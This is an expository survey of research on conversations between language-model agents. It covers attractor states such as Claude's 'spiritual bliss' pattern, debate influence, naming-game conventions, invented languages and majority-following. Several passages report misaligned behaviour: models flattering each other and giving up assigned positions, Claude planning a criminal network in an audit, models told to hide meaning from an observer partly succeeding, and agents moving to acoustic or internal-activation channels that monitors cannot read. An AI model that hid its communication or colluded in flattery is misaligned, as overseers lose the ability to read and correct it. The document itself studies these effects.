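The regions where these conversations settle are also wide. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 and grew for the other five models. For Claude Opus it more than doubled in 10 turns. "Attractor" is a loose word for what these five models do, since it implies that conversations converge.

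Several checks support the idea that the regions are characteristic of the models. The supporter and opposer roles might have produced the pattern, so Ko and Geiping replaced both with a neutral "discussant", and the conversations still separated by model. They repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar regions. The overall pattern also held with a different embedding model.

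### Which model moves

When two different models talked to each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. The gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano shrank by 68 per cent, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.266. GPT-4.1 nano, which Ko and Geiping describe as highly malleable, moved most, with an average pull of 0.665. Claude Haiku's dominance was 0.538 over Nemotron, 0.507 over GPT-4o mini, 0.484 over Gemini Flash and 0.263 over Grok 4.1. Its dominance over Qwen 3.5 was 0.042, which is within the margin of error.

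A pull near 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a partner influenced the model. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, three unrelated points with similar spread form a nearly equilateral triangle. If a model's mixed-play endpoint were unrelated to both self-play endpoints, it would therefore project onto roughly the midpoint of the line between them, giving a pull of about 0.5 and an off-axis drift of about 0.87. Grok 4.1 averaged 0.517 and 0.888, and it came at most 12 per cent closer to any partner, so its pull is poor evidence that its partners influenced it.

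Models with scattered endpoints will also tend to look easier to move. This makes the figure for GPT-4.1 nano doubtful, since it was the most scattered of the seven models in mixed-play and had only one partner, GPT-4o mini. The two converged strongly, but it is less clear which one moved toward the other. The result for Claude Haiku is firmer, because its spread was about four times that of Gemini Flash, which should have made it look easier to move, and it still moved less.

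### Traits and stances

To interpret the movement, Ko and Geiping had another language model score every message for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku stood out for meta-commentary, or remarks about the conversation itself, averaging 0.331 compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Its partners scored 0.151 higher on this trait, on average, than they did in self-play. In a debate about phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their agreement or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to comment on the discussion too.

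Flattery also spread between models. Models flattered more when paired with Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 or GPT-4o mini than they did in self-play, by 0.116, 0.097 and 0.080 respectively. When Gemini Flash Lite debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the two stopped arguing and began thanking each other. Most debates moved somewhat in this direction. Average agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.279 in the first few turns to 0.688 in the last few.

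To measure stance, each agent rated six statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. With neutral roles, each model settled at its own level, with Grok 4.1 above the midpoint and Claude Haiku below it. In mixed-play debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents moved towards the middle from both sides, and some GPT agents told to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance throughout, so an agent can evidently become more agreeable in tone without giving up its position.

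### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic reported the best-known attractor in May 2025, about a year before these measurements, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing its tests of the model. In one test, researchers connected two copies of Claude and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". They analysed the words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

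In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the two copies soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to poetic and spiritual language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in the average transcript. Anthropic reported that one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

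The system card applies the higher figure only to conversations that turn to the subject of consciousness, and uses the vaguer "most" for those that reach the spiritual stage. Later accounts often apply the higher figure to the whole pattern. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, for example, reports that about 100 per cent of open-ended conversations reach the blissful stage, and Ko and Geiping put the share above 90 per cent.

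The state also appeared when Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In Anthropic's automated audits of this kind, about 13 per cent of conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, where the auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended with phrases from Zen Buddhism. Anthropic had not trained Claude to do this and had seen no comparable state.

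When the two copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage.

### Small leanings that build up

The most popular explanation is amplification. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander compares the conversations to an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce the copy, hundreds of times. Each copy differed slightly from the last, always in the same direction, until the picture was a caricature with nothing of the original left. Alexander suggests that Claude has a slight leaning towards talk of consciousness and bliss, too small to notice in an answer about genetics, and that two instances of Claude reinforce it in each other until it dominates the conversation.

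A simple model shows why the absence of a task would matter. Suppose that each message adds a push b in some direction, and that everything else in the context, such as a user's question, removes a fraction c of what has built up. The leaning settles where the two balance, at b/c. With b = 1 and c = 0.5 it settles at 2. With no task and a partner that shares the leaning, c might be 0.02, and the same push builds up to 50. (The two-agent example in the previous section had no such push, so its agents could only meet somewhere between their starting styles.)

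Some of the evidence fits the simple model. Sam Bowman, who worked on the Anthropic experiments, said in an interview that amplification "feels about right" (Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God*). Prompts that steered the conversation elsewhere prevented the state, as the model predicts. The self-play debates contain milder examples. Nemotron's emphatic style turned into slogans that both agents repeated word for word, and GPT-4o mini's politeness became an exchange of compliments.

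The phases are harder to explain. One of the interviewers pointed out that a self-amplifying tendency should make the conversation more and more manic, but instead it gradually falls nearly silent. Fish agreed that the changes of phase don't look like the effect of a single tendency. Amplification also doesn't always happen. In Ko and Geiping's neutral-role debates, the models' stances levelled off without becoming steadily more extreme.

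It also doesn't explain why this leaning dominates. Alexander suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be warm, open-minded and curious, and that in human writing such characters are often "kind of a hippie". He offers this as a theory, without experimental evidence. Other models settle into different patterns. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, which reports 30-turn conversations, two copies of GPT-5.2 kept revising a template for a career plan and asking each other for personal details that neither had.

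### Drift from the assistant character

A second explanation is that, over a long conversation, models tend to slip out of the helpful assistant character that developers train them to play. Ko and Geiping summarise two studies of this. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that copies of Llama 2 talking to each other drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. In 2026, Lu and colleagues identified a direction in a model's internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", along which models move away from the assistant character as a conversation goes on. Models moved furthest when users seemed vulnerable or the conversation turned to the model's own nature.

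Two copies of Claude discussing their own consciousness would be a strong case of the latter. With no human user present, little in the context prompts the model to act as an assistant, and it may default to whatever other character its training has made most likely. "The Void", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, argues that developers never properly defined the assistant, so the model has to fill the gap with patterns from its training text.

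Bowman and Fish both found this way of thinking about models useful, though Fish thought people can take it too far, because some of the characters are robust and persistent. The evidence for drift is also indirect, since neither study set out to explain the bliss pattern. A direct test would track a model's position on the Assistant Axis during such a conversation and check whether it moves before the spiritual language begins. Drift and amplification could easily both be at work, because a small step away from the assistant can be amplified like any other leaning.

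Some of the pattern may have a simpler explanation than either account gives. Bowman describes the models discussing a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, then expressing gratitude, and only then entering the blissful state. Copies that could leave the conversation did so at about that stage. The thanks, the short messages and the silence could partly be a prolonged goodbye between models that can't end the conversation.

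### Conversations of 60 messages

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen looked for the bliss state in newer models from several companies. They gave two copies of a model the same instruction, which said that they were AI agents with complete freedom to explore any topic. Each conversation opened with "Hello!" and ran to 60 messages. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then placed each conversation in one of six phases. The last two, spiritual convergence and symbolic compression, counted as bliss.

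Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash all reached those phases before the conversation was half over and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. One Grok conversation turned into a court case in which each message announced the next hearing or appeal. GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth and then discussed how to lay it out as a PDF.

Some models from other developers therefore show the pattern too, and some of Anthropic's don't. The classifications should be treated with some caution, because the judge's instructions described the bliss attractor as a documented tendency of conversations between AIs, which could bias the judge toward finding it, and because Claude Sonnet was also grading its own conversations. The opening also mattered, as all five of DeepSeek's ordinary conversations reached bliss but none of the three that began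 with an arithmetic problem did.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then gave each model two questionnaires, with the finished conversation still in its context. Psychologists designed one of them to measure how good, safe, enticing and alive people find the world. Without a conversation, the models scored below the human average on all four qualities. After the conversation, all four scores rose and came closer to the human range. The opening instruction alone produced part of this rise, and the conversation added more.

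On the second questionnaire, on philosophy, models became more likely to choose moral relativism and determinism and to describe nature as conscious. Claude Haiku answered all 42 questions before its conversation and declined all of them afterwards. The models' parameters never changed, so these are shifts in how a model responds with a particular text in its context.

### Whether the models became safer

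The most surprising result is that several models responded more safely to harmful requests after a conversation. The researchers used 300 such requests, on subjects such as biology and chemistry, and had GPT-4o mini label each reply safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies rose clearly for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modestly for Grok and barely for GPT-4.1 nano. The two Claude models were already near the maximum. Gains were larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but the conversations that did and did not end that way mostly involved different models. An arithmetic conversation also made DeepSeek safer, which suggests that spiritual content is not essential.

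A model can raise this score just by refusing more. An instruction to act as an accountant who helps clients evade taxes sharply increased both safe replies and refusals of harmless questions. To check whether the conversations had the same effect, the researchers used 250 questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these after a conversation than before, so general caution does not explain their gains. Grok refused about six times as many, which may fully explain its modest gain. Qwen was no longer available for this test, so one of the three large gains remains unchecked.

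The scoring method is a more serious problem. Its definition of "safe" includes replies that give no useful information, offer only general knowledge or seem to misunderstand the request. Each reply was also limited to 256 tokens. A model that has just spent 30 turns writing about stillness may well answer a dangerous question with something vague or poetic, which would count as safe. The researchers excluded incoherent replies, but a vague reply can be coherent. GPT-4o mini's labels agreed closely with GPT-4.1's, which shows that the two models apply the definition in the same way but doesn't address how broad the definition is.

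The test with harmless questions would miss this too, because it counts refusals and a vague answer is not a refusal. A better check would be to ask the same models ordinary technical questions after the same conversations and grade how useful the answers are. If usefulness fell along with harmful content, the safety gain would largely be a side effect of the conversations making the models less informative. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answered the questionnaires but did not take part in the conversations, so it is unknown whether any of this applies to them.

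## How shared conventions and new languages arise

Agents sometimes do better if they all make the same choice, and it hardly matters which one. For example, two programs that exchange dates need to agree whether the day or the month comes first. A group has a convention when its members share an arbitrary choice of this kind because each expects the others to make it. By contrast, agents usually gain nothing by picking up each other's wording. People often arrive at conventions without a vote or a leader, and groups of language models can too. Models can also invent words and notations, though mostly when someone asks them to or limits what they can write.

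### The naming game by hand

Researchers study conventions with the naming game, which grew out of work by Luc Steels in 1995. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) set out the standard rules in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. Each agent starts with an empty list of names for the same object. In each round, two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as listener. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it.

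With three agents and two names, a game might go like this:

| Round | Speaker → listener | Name | Match? | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | lum (invented) | No | lum | lum | – |
| 2 | C → B | dak (invented) | No | lum | lum, dak | dak |
| 3 | B → A | lum | Yes | lum | lum | dak |
| 4 | A → C | lum | No | lum | lum | dak, lum |
| 5 | B → C | lum | Yes | lum | lum | lum |

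Chance decided this game in round 3, when B had two names and happened to say "lum". If B had said "dak", A and B would each have had both names and C would have had only "dak", which would have made "dak" the favourite. No agent had information about what the whole group was doing. In large groups with no limit on new names, the number of meetings needed for agreement grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents. A group four times as large needs about eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per agent.

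De Nobili and colleagues then had small language models make the listener's decision. The model was given its list and a word and answered yes or no, and a yes counted as a match. Groups of 150 agents usually settled on one English word even though the models made many mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B accepted words that were not on its list, and Phi-3 often rejected words that were on its list. With the least random sampling, Phi-3's groups failed to agree before the simulation ended. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because the models were asked whether to add the word to the list. "No" is a sensible answer for a word already on the list, but the researchers counted it as a failure to recognise the word.

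### Groups that agree on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let language models make all the choices. In their version, two agents each pick a letter at the same time from a fixed pool. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's context contains both players' choices, the results and its own score from its last five rounds. The software shuffles the order of the letters every time, so that no letter is favored by always coming first.

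The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points in a 100-round game with "Player 2". It doesn't mention a group, or that Player 2 is usually a different agent each round. So agents have a reason to match their current partner, but no reason to seek a convention for the whole group.

The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group had 24 agents that ran the same model and chose from a pool of ten letters. At first, matches were rare and several letters stayed about equally popular, but then one letter quickly took over. Every model except Llama 2 had a shared convention by population round 15. The researchers' later papers define a population round as a number of meetings equal to the number of agents. If the same definition applies here, 15 rounds are 360 meetings, with each agent taking part in about 30.

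The researchers also tested groups of up to 200 agents and pools of up to 26 letters, with Llama 3 only. The groups still reached agreement, and the larger ones needed about as many rounds as the smaller ones.

### A bias that the first choice doesn't show

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though every letter works equally well, and the favourites differed between models. Part of this comes from preferences the agents start with. Given the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had any memory, and their groups settled on A. In the ten-letter pool, which had no A, single agents running on Claude or Llama 2 showed no detectable preference, but their groups still favoured certain letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

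The researchers cut the pool to Q and M to trace the origin of the bias. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference in the first round, but M won all 40 games with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. The Claude result is weak evidence of bias, since a fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time.

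The researchers looked most closely at Llama 3.1. In its second round, an agent kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch, with almost no difference between the letters. These two habits could not produce a convention by themselves. When an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M and both switch, they swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement must therefore come from how agents respond to longer histories.

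By the third round, those responses were lopsided:

| First two rounds | Partner's latest letter | Chance of choosing it next |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Q against M, then M against Q | Q | 45.1% |
| Chose M against Q, then Q against M | M | 84.8% |
| Matched on M, then chose M against Q | Q | 84.1% |
| Matched on Q, then chose Q against M | M | 93.6% |

The first two histories are identical except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would copy its partner equally often in both, but Llama 3.1 copied an M almost twice as often as a Q. The last two histories are also identical except for this swap, and they show a smaller difference in the same direction. The chance of choosing M averaged 56.3 per cent over the eight most likely histories.

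A lead of that size tends to grow. If 56.3 per cent of agents choose M, about 32 per cent of random pairs match on M and 19 per cent on Q. More agents then remember succeeding with M than with Q, and agents rarely abandon a letter that has just worked.

The members are therefore unbiased only in a narrow sense. Each agent favours M only after particular histories, so a test with an empty memory does not reveal the bias. Instruction tuning does not seem to be the cause, since the base version of Llama 3.1, tested with two random strings, chose one of them 50.6 per cent of the time in the first round and 63 per cent in the second.

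### Why larger groups are more predictable

If the bias is in the responses, researchers can measure it without running a group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each of two words after every possible five-round history. Simulated agents then chose words using these probabilities, which made very large groups practical to study. The results closely matched those from groups of actual models.

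The eleven pairs of words included "her" and "his", "old" and "young", and "straight" and "gay". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that agents had at the start and sometimes created a new one. It could also reverse a preference, as when Llama agents initially preferred "straight" but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Phi-4 and QwQ groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his", although the four models' first choices were nearly the same.

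Larger groups were more predictable. A few lucky early matches can lead a small group to agree on either word, but in a large group luck averages out and the lopsided responses determine the result. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a regularity counts as a norm only if the group could have settled on something else. Above the threshold, repeated games always end the same way, so the paper calls the shared word "social scaffolding" rather than a norm. By the same reasoning, the word is not much of a convention either, because the model has in effect already determined the choice. Small experiments can therefore make a group's choice look more open than it would be in a large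 deployment.

### Committed minorities

A committed minority, meaning a few agents that never give up an alternative, can sometimes overturn a group's convention. Suppose everyone uses M, and then some agents start always choosing Q. The others now sometimes fail to match their partners, and some of them try Q. If enough do, ordinary agents also begin to match each other on Q, which leads more of them to adopt it. If there are too few committed agents, the others' memories refill with M faster than Q can spread.

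Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one letter and counted how many committed agents it took to overturn it:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the stronger letter | To overturn Q, the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

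The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Overturning M with Llama 2 required two-thirds of the group to be committed agents, so a minority was not enough. For Claude, the two letters were equally hard to overturn, which fits its weak preference for M. In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent. Claude's result is one agent below that, since one agent in a group of 24 is 4 per cent.

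The Llama 3 figures are not directly comparable with the rest. Those agents remembered only three rounds, which probably made them easier to sway, and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten.

In all these games, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using the response records from the four models in the group-size study. On the most uneven network, a few agents had many contacts and most had only a handful. The median tipping point on that network was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest contacts. For most of the models, groups on networks were also easier to overturn than groups in which everyone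 could meet. The percentages in the table may therefore overstate the safety of real systems.

### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the original experiment. The first is that agreement in the naming game is trivial, because agents keep only the matched name after a success, which makes later matches on that name more likely. They found this rule in the experiment's code.

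Their main objection is that the models may have read about such games. They showed 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it, but they were worse at predicting the outcome. The agents could therefore be acting out what their training text says about these games, and an observer could not tell from their behaviour alone whether they were.

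Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in a published *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They call the matching rule a standard part of the naming game and point out that it helps every name equally, so it can't explain why some names win more often. To address prior knowledge, they asked several models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every model answered one player. A model that assumes it has a single partner will treat repeating a success as the best plan, but if every pair stuck to its first shared letter, different pairs would hold different letters and the group would never agree. They also argue that if agents were reciting a known ending, they would not give way to a committed minority, and Llama 3.1 groups would not abandon an established letter unprompted.

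The two sides are partly answering different questions. Barrie and Törnberg show that the models know a sensible rule for playing with one partner, which may well explain why agents reliably keep a letter that works. This knowledge doesn't explain the outcome for the group, because the balance between two letters stays the same when agents keep their letter after a match and switch after a mismatch. General knowledge of coordination games also couldn't lead a model to prefer M to Q.

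The reply's argument from committed minorities is less decisive. It rules out the possibility that the models had memorised the outcome, but agents that had learned from their training text to copy a partner after repeated failures would also give way to a committed minority. The experiment is therefore good evidence that local choices add up to a group convention, but it is poor evidence that the models invented their way of making those choices.

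*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment without several of the disputed features. Agents received no points, and nothing happened when two labels matched. The listener just added the label it heard to a memory of the last 20. The groups still reached agreement, so neither a reward nor the matching rule is necessary. However, the prompt still described players repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing, so a model could have recognised the game. The next section discusses why models follow a majority without a reward.

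This experiment also used newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.5, and mixed stronger and weaker models from the same family. Each model began with a memory full of its own meaningless five-letter label. With 12 agents of each kind, the larger model's label won 67 per cent of games in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81 per cent for Claude and 83 per cent for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of games, close to an even split. A stronger model can evidently set a convention for weaker ones even when no label is more correct than another.

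### Invented words for coloured shapes

A language is more than a single name, because its speakers can combine parts to describe things they have never described before. Researchers use referential games to study how such structure arises. In these games, a speaker describes a target with an invented word, and a listener has to pick the target out of several candidates.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, had two copies of Llama 3 70B play a game about 27 items. Each item had one of three shapes, one of three colours and a number from one to three, all given as text. Each item started with a random word, such as "watopo", so similar items did not have similar words. Each agent saw 15 items with their words in its context, and the two then played four rounds of 30 turns. Whenever an agent produced a new word for an item, that word replaced the old one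 in its own vocabulary.

The agents succeeded in about 70 per cent of turns in the first round and 75 per cent later, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The later improvement was not statistically significant, but the words became more systematic. In the most structured of the 15 runs, one agent ended with these words for the orange items:

| | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | sutisu | sunupepi | sutupitite |
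| Shape 2 | ginusu | ginupepi | ginupitite |
| Shape 3 | wipisu | wipupepi | wipipitite |

The beginning of each word gives the shape and the end gives the number. The agent had never seen words for four of these nine items, and built them from the same parts. The words largely stopped marking colour. "Ginupepi", for example, meant two of shape 2 in orange, green or blue. Across the runs, only 62 per cent of the words agents produced were distinct, and words grew longer as the game went on. People, who have to remember the words, usually shorten them in similar experiments.

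A follow-up, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), added 15 pairs of people and 15 mixed pairs of one person and one model. The human pairs improved from 52 to 80 per cent success over the four rounds. Their words were shorter than the models' and more often distinct (84 per cent). Mixed pairs reached 66 per cent. The researchers had told the people in these pairs that their partner was human, and nine of the 15 believed it.

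The mixed pairs' languages resembled those of the human pairs more than those of the model pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner, which fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT adapts to its users' wording more than they adapt to its. The languages made by two models look less suited to people, because their words are long and each has several meanings, but neither study asked people to learn one or tested how hard they are to use.

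### Leaving ordinary language

The best-known case of bots departing from English predates today's language models. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes how Facebook researchers trained bots to bargain over a set of objects, first on human negotiations and then further to get good deals. When bots practised with each other, their messages turned into strings such as ["balls have zero to me to me"], which Poetry Foundation's *'balls have zero to me to me...'* (2017) quotes from an article in The Atlantic.

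The researcher Dhruv Batra, quoted in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, explained that the bots drifted from English because there was "no reward to sticking to English language". Training rewarded them for the deals they reached, so any wording that led to a good deal worked as well as English. According to The Independent, the researchers stopped the chats because they wanted bots that could talk to people, though some reports suggested that Facebook had ended them in alarm.

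The same pressure can affect agents that start out fluent in human language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and were then trained on a reward unrelated to language. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary usage unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning. In both cases training changed the agents' parameters, whereas the agents in the naming and shape games only had new text in their contexts.

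Evidence from 2026 on models with fixed parameters mostly concerns what they do under limits or instructions, rather than how they drift by themselves. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models that can read images describe one picture so that another model could pick it out of ten. When GPT-4o could use only one word, it invented that word 64 per cent of the time for pictures of geometric objects and 14 per cent for photographs, with coinages such as "Surfdog". It almost never invented words when allowed two or more, and Qwen2-VL never invented any.

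Telling GPT-4o to devise a concise language had a much larger effect. With descriptions of about ten characters, its partner identified 89 per cent of flags, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary language. The invented languages also did better on photographs. A receiver given no information about the new language did much worse. Models told to hide their meaning from an observer partly succeeded.

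In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) applied the idea to reasoning by asking models to invent compact notations for solving problems. They kept the notations that gave correct answers in few tokens and had the models refine them over several generations. With these notations, the models wrote a third to a sixth as many tokens as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, at similar accuracy. This count excludes the tokens needed to explain the notation in the prompt, although software can reuse that text across many questions. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) extends the approach by prompting models to create encodings for arbitrary content.

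Engineers can also remove language from the exchange. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) mentions a 2025 demonstration in which two agents switched to an acoustic protocol after detecting that they were both machines. Other systems pass a model's internal calculations to another model in place of text. These can carry far more information than words, but a person monitoring the agents has no message to read.

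## How agents follow the majority

In most versions of the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time and gains something by matching its partner's choice. On a discussion board or in a large team, an agent can often see what everyone else has chosen, and models tend to pick the most popular option even when they gain nothing by it. Researchers have found that this tendency follows a simple formula. Whether the tendency does harm depends mostly on what the agents are choosing between and how much they know about the options.

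### A choice between two letters

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, Science Advances, 2026) describes the simplest version of the experiment. Each agent supports one of two meaningless options, the letters k and z, and the group starts evenly divided. At each step, the software picks an agent at random and shows it which letter every other agent supports, listing the others under random names such as "X7v". The prompt calls the other agents the agent's friends and asks which letter it wants to support.

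The prompt doesn't mention agreement, and the agents get no reward for it. They have no memory of earlier steps, and the list leaves out their own current letter, so they can base their choice on little except the other agents' choices. Because models favour some words over others, such as "yes" over "no", the researchers used single letters, between which the models are nearly neutral. The software swapped the two letters at random so that any small preference would cancel out.

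Let N be the number of agents, and let m be the number supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by N. An even split gives m = 0, and m is 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For all ten models, the chance that an agent chooses k was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number β is the majority force. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always joins the bigger side.

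Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, so m = 0.2. With β = 2, tanh(0.4) is 0.38 and an agent chooses k with probability P = 0.69. An agent that copied a random name on the list would choose k about 60 per cent of the time, so an agent with β = 2 amplifies the majority it sees. If the split were 45 to 5, the agent with β = 2 would choose k 96 per cent of the time.

### From a small lead to a unanimous group

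Count a choice of k as +1 and a choice of z as −1. The average choice is then 2P − 1, which equals tanh(βm). If this is larger than the current m, k's lead tends to grow, and if it is smaller, the lead tends to shrink. The group therefore settles where the two are equal:

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. Whether the group stays there depends on β, because for small m the right-hand side is roughly βm. When β is below 1, any lead shrinks on average and the group hovers around an even split. When β is above 1, even a tiny chance lead tends to grow until the curve flattens out. With β = 2, the lead stops growing at m ≈ 0.96, where about 98 per cent of agents support the same letter.

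Whether the last 2 per cent ever come round depends on the size of the group. For larger values of β, the share of dissenters is roughly e^(−2β), so their number is about N·e^(−2β). If that is one agent or fewer, ordinary luck soon produces a moment when everyone agrees, and the simulation ends. If it is 20, they would all have to switch at about the same time, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. The boundary lies where N·e^(−2β) = 1, or

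β = ½ ln N.

For 1,000 agents this is about 3.5:

| Majority force | What a group of 1,000 does |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Stays near an even split |
| Between 1 and 3.5 | Forms a majority, but some agents always dissent |
| Above 3.5 | Soon becomes unanimous |

Physicists have long used these equations to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the others but heat disturbs this alignment.

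### How large a group can agree

A model's majority force falls as the group grows, while the force needed for unanimity rises. Each model therefore has a critical group size at which the two are equal. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives this size for four of the models. The last column shows the majority force that the formula implies at that size.

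| Model | Critical group size | Implied β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000, possibly more | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested | At least 3.5 |

The critical size tends to grow exponentially with a model's general language ability. The journal version covers the same ten models as the 2024 preprint, so all of them date from 2024 or earlier. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the largest group in which current models could reach agreement.

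The "human scale" in the paper's title refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo, puts it at 150 to 200, and ScienceAlert at 150 to 300. The comparison is loose because Dunbar's number is about people who know one another, and all these agents knew about each other was a letter in a list. A group of a thousand people could probably also agree on a letter if they could see a running tally of the votes.

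The formula implies that while β is above 1, most of the group supports one letter at any moment. A few agents dissent, but not always the same ones, because agents without memory can't stick to a decision. The press release instead describes groups above the critical size as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision.

### Options the models already favour

Real choices are seldom between k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "globalism" and "nationalism". They used nine newer models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3. One more number, h, was enough to describe the results:

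P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The bias h is positive when the model favours the first option, and it has the same effect as a head start in the vote. The interesting case is a group in which most agents support the option that the model likes less. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, the group stays there, because the majority each agent sees outweighs its bias. The largest bias that a majority can hold down in this way is

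h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 it is about 0.27. An agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 chooses its favourite 69 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split. Yet a large group of such agents that starts out almost unanimous for the other option will settle with about 94 per cent still supporting it.

The share of opinion pairs in the range where a group can get stuck like this was more than 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to self-identification. When 90 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups always ended up supporting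 renewable energy, whatever the starting split.

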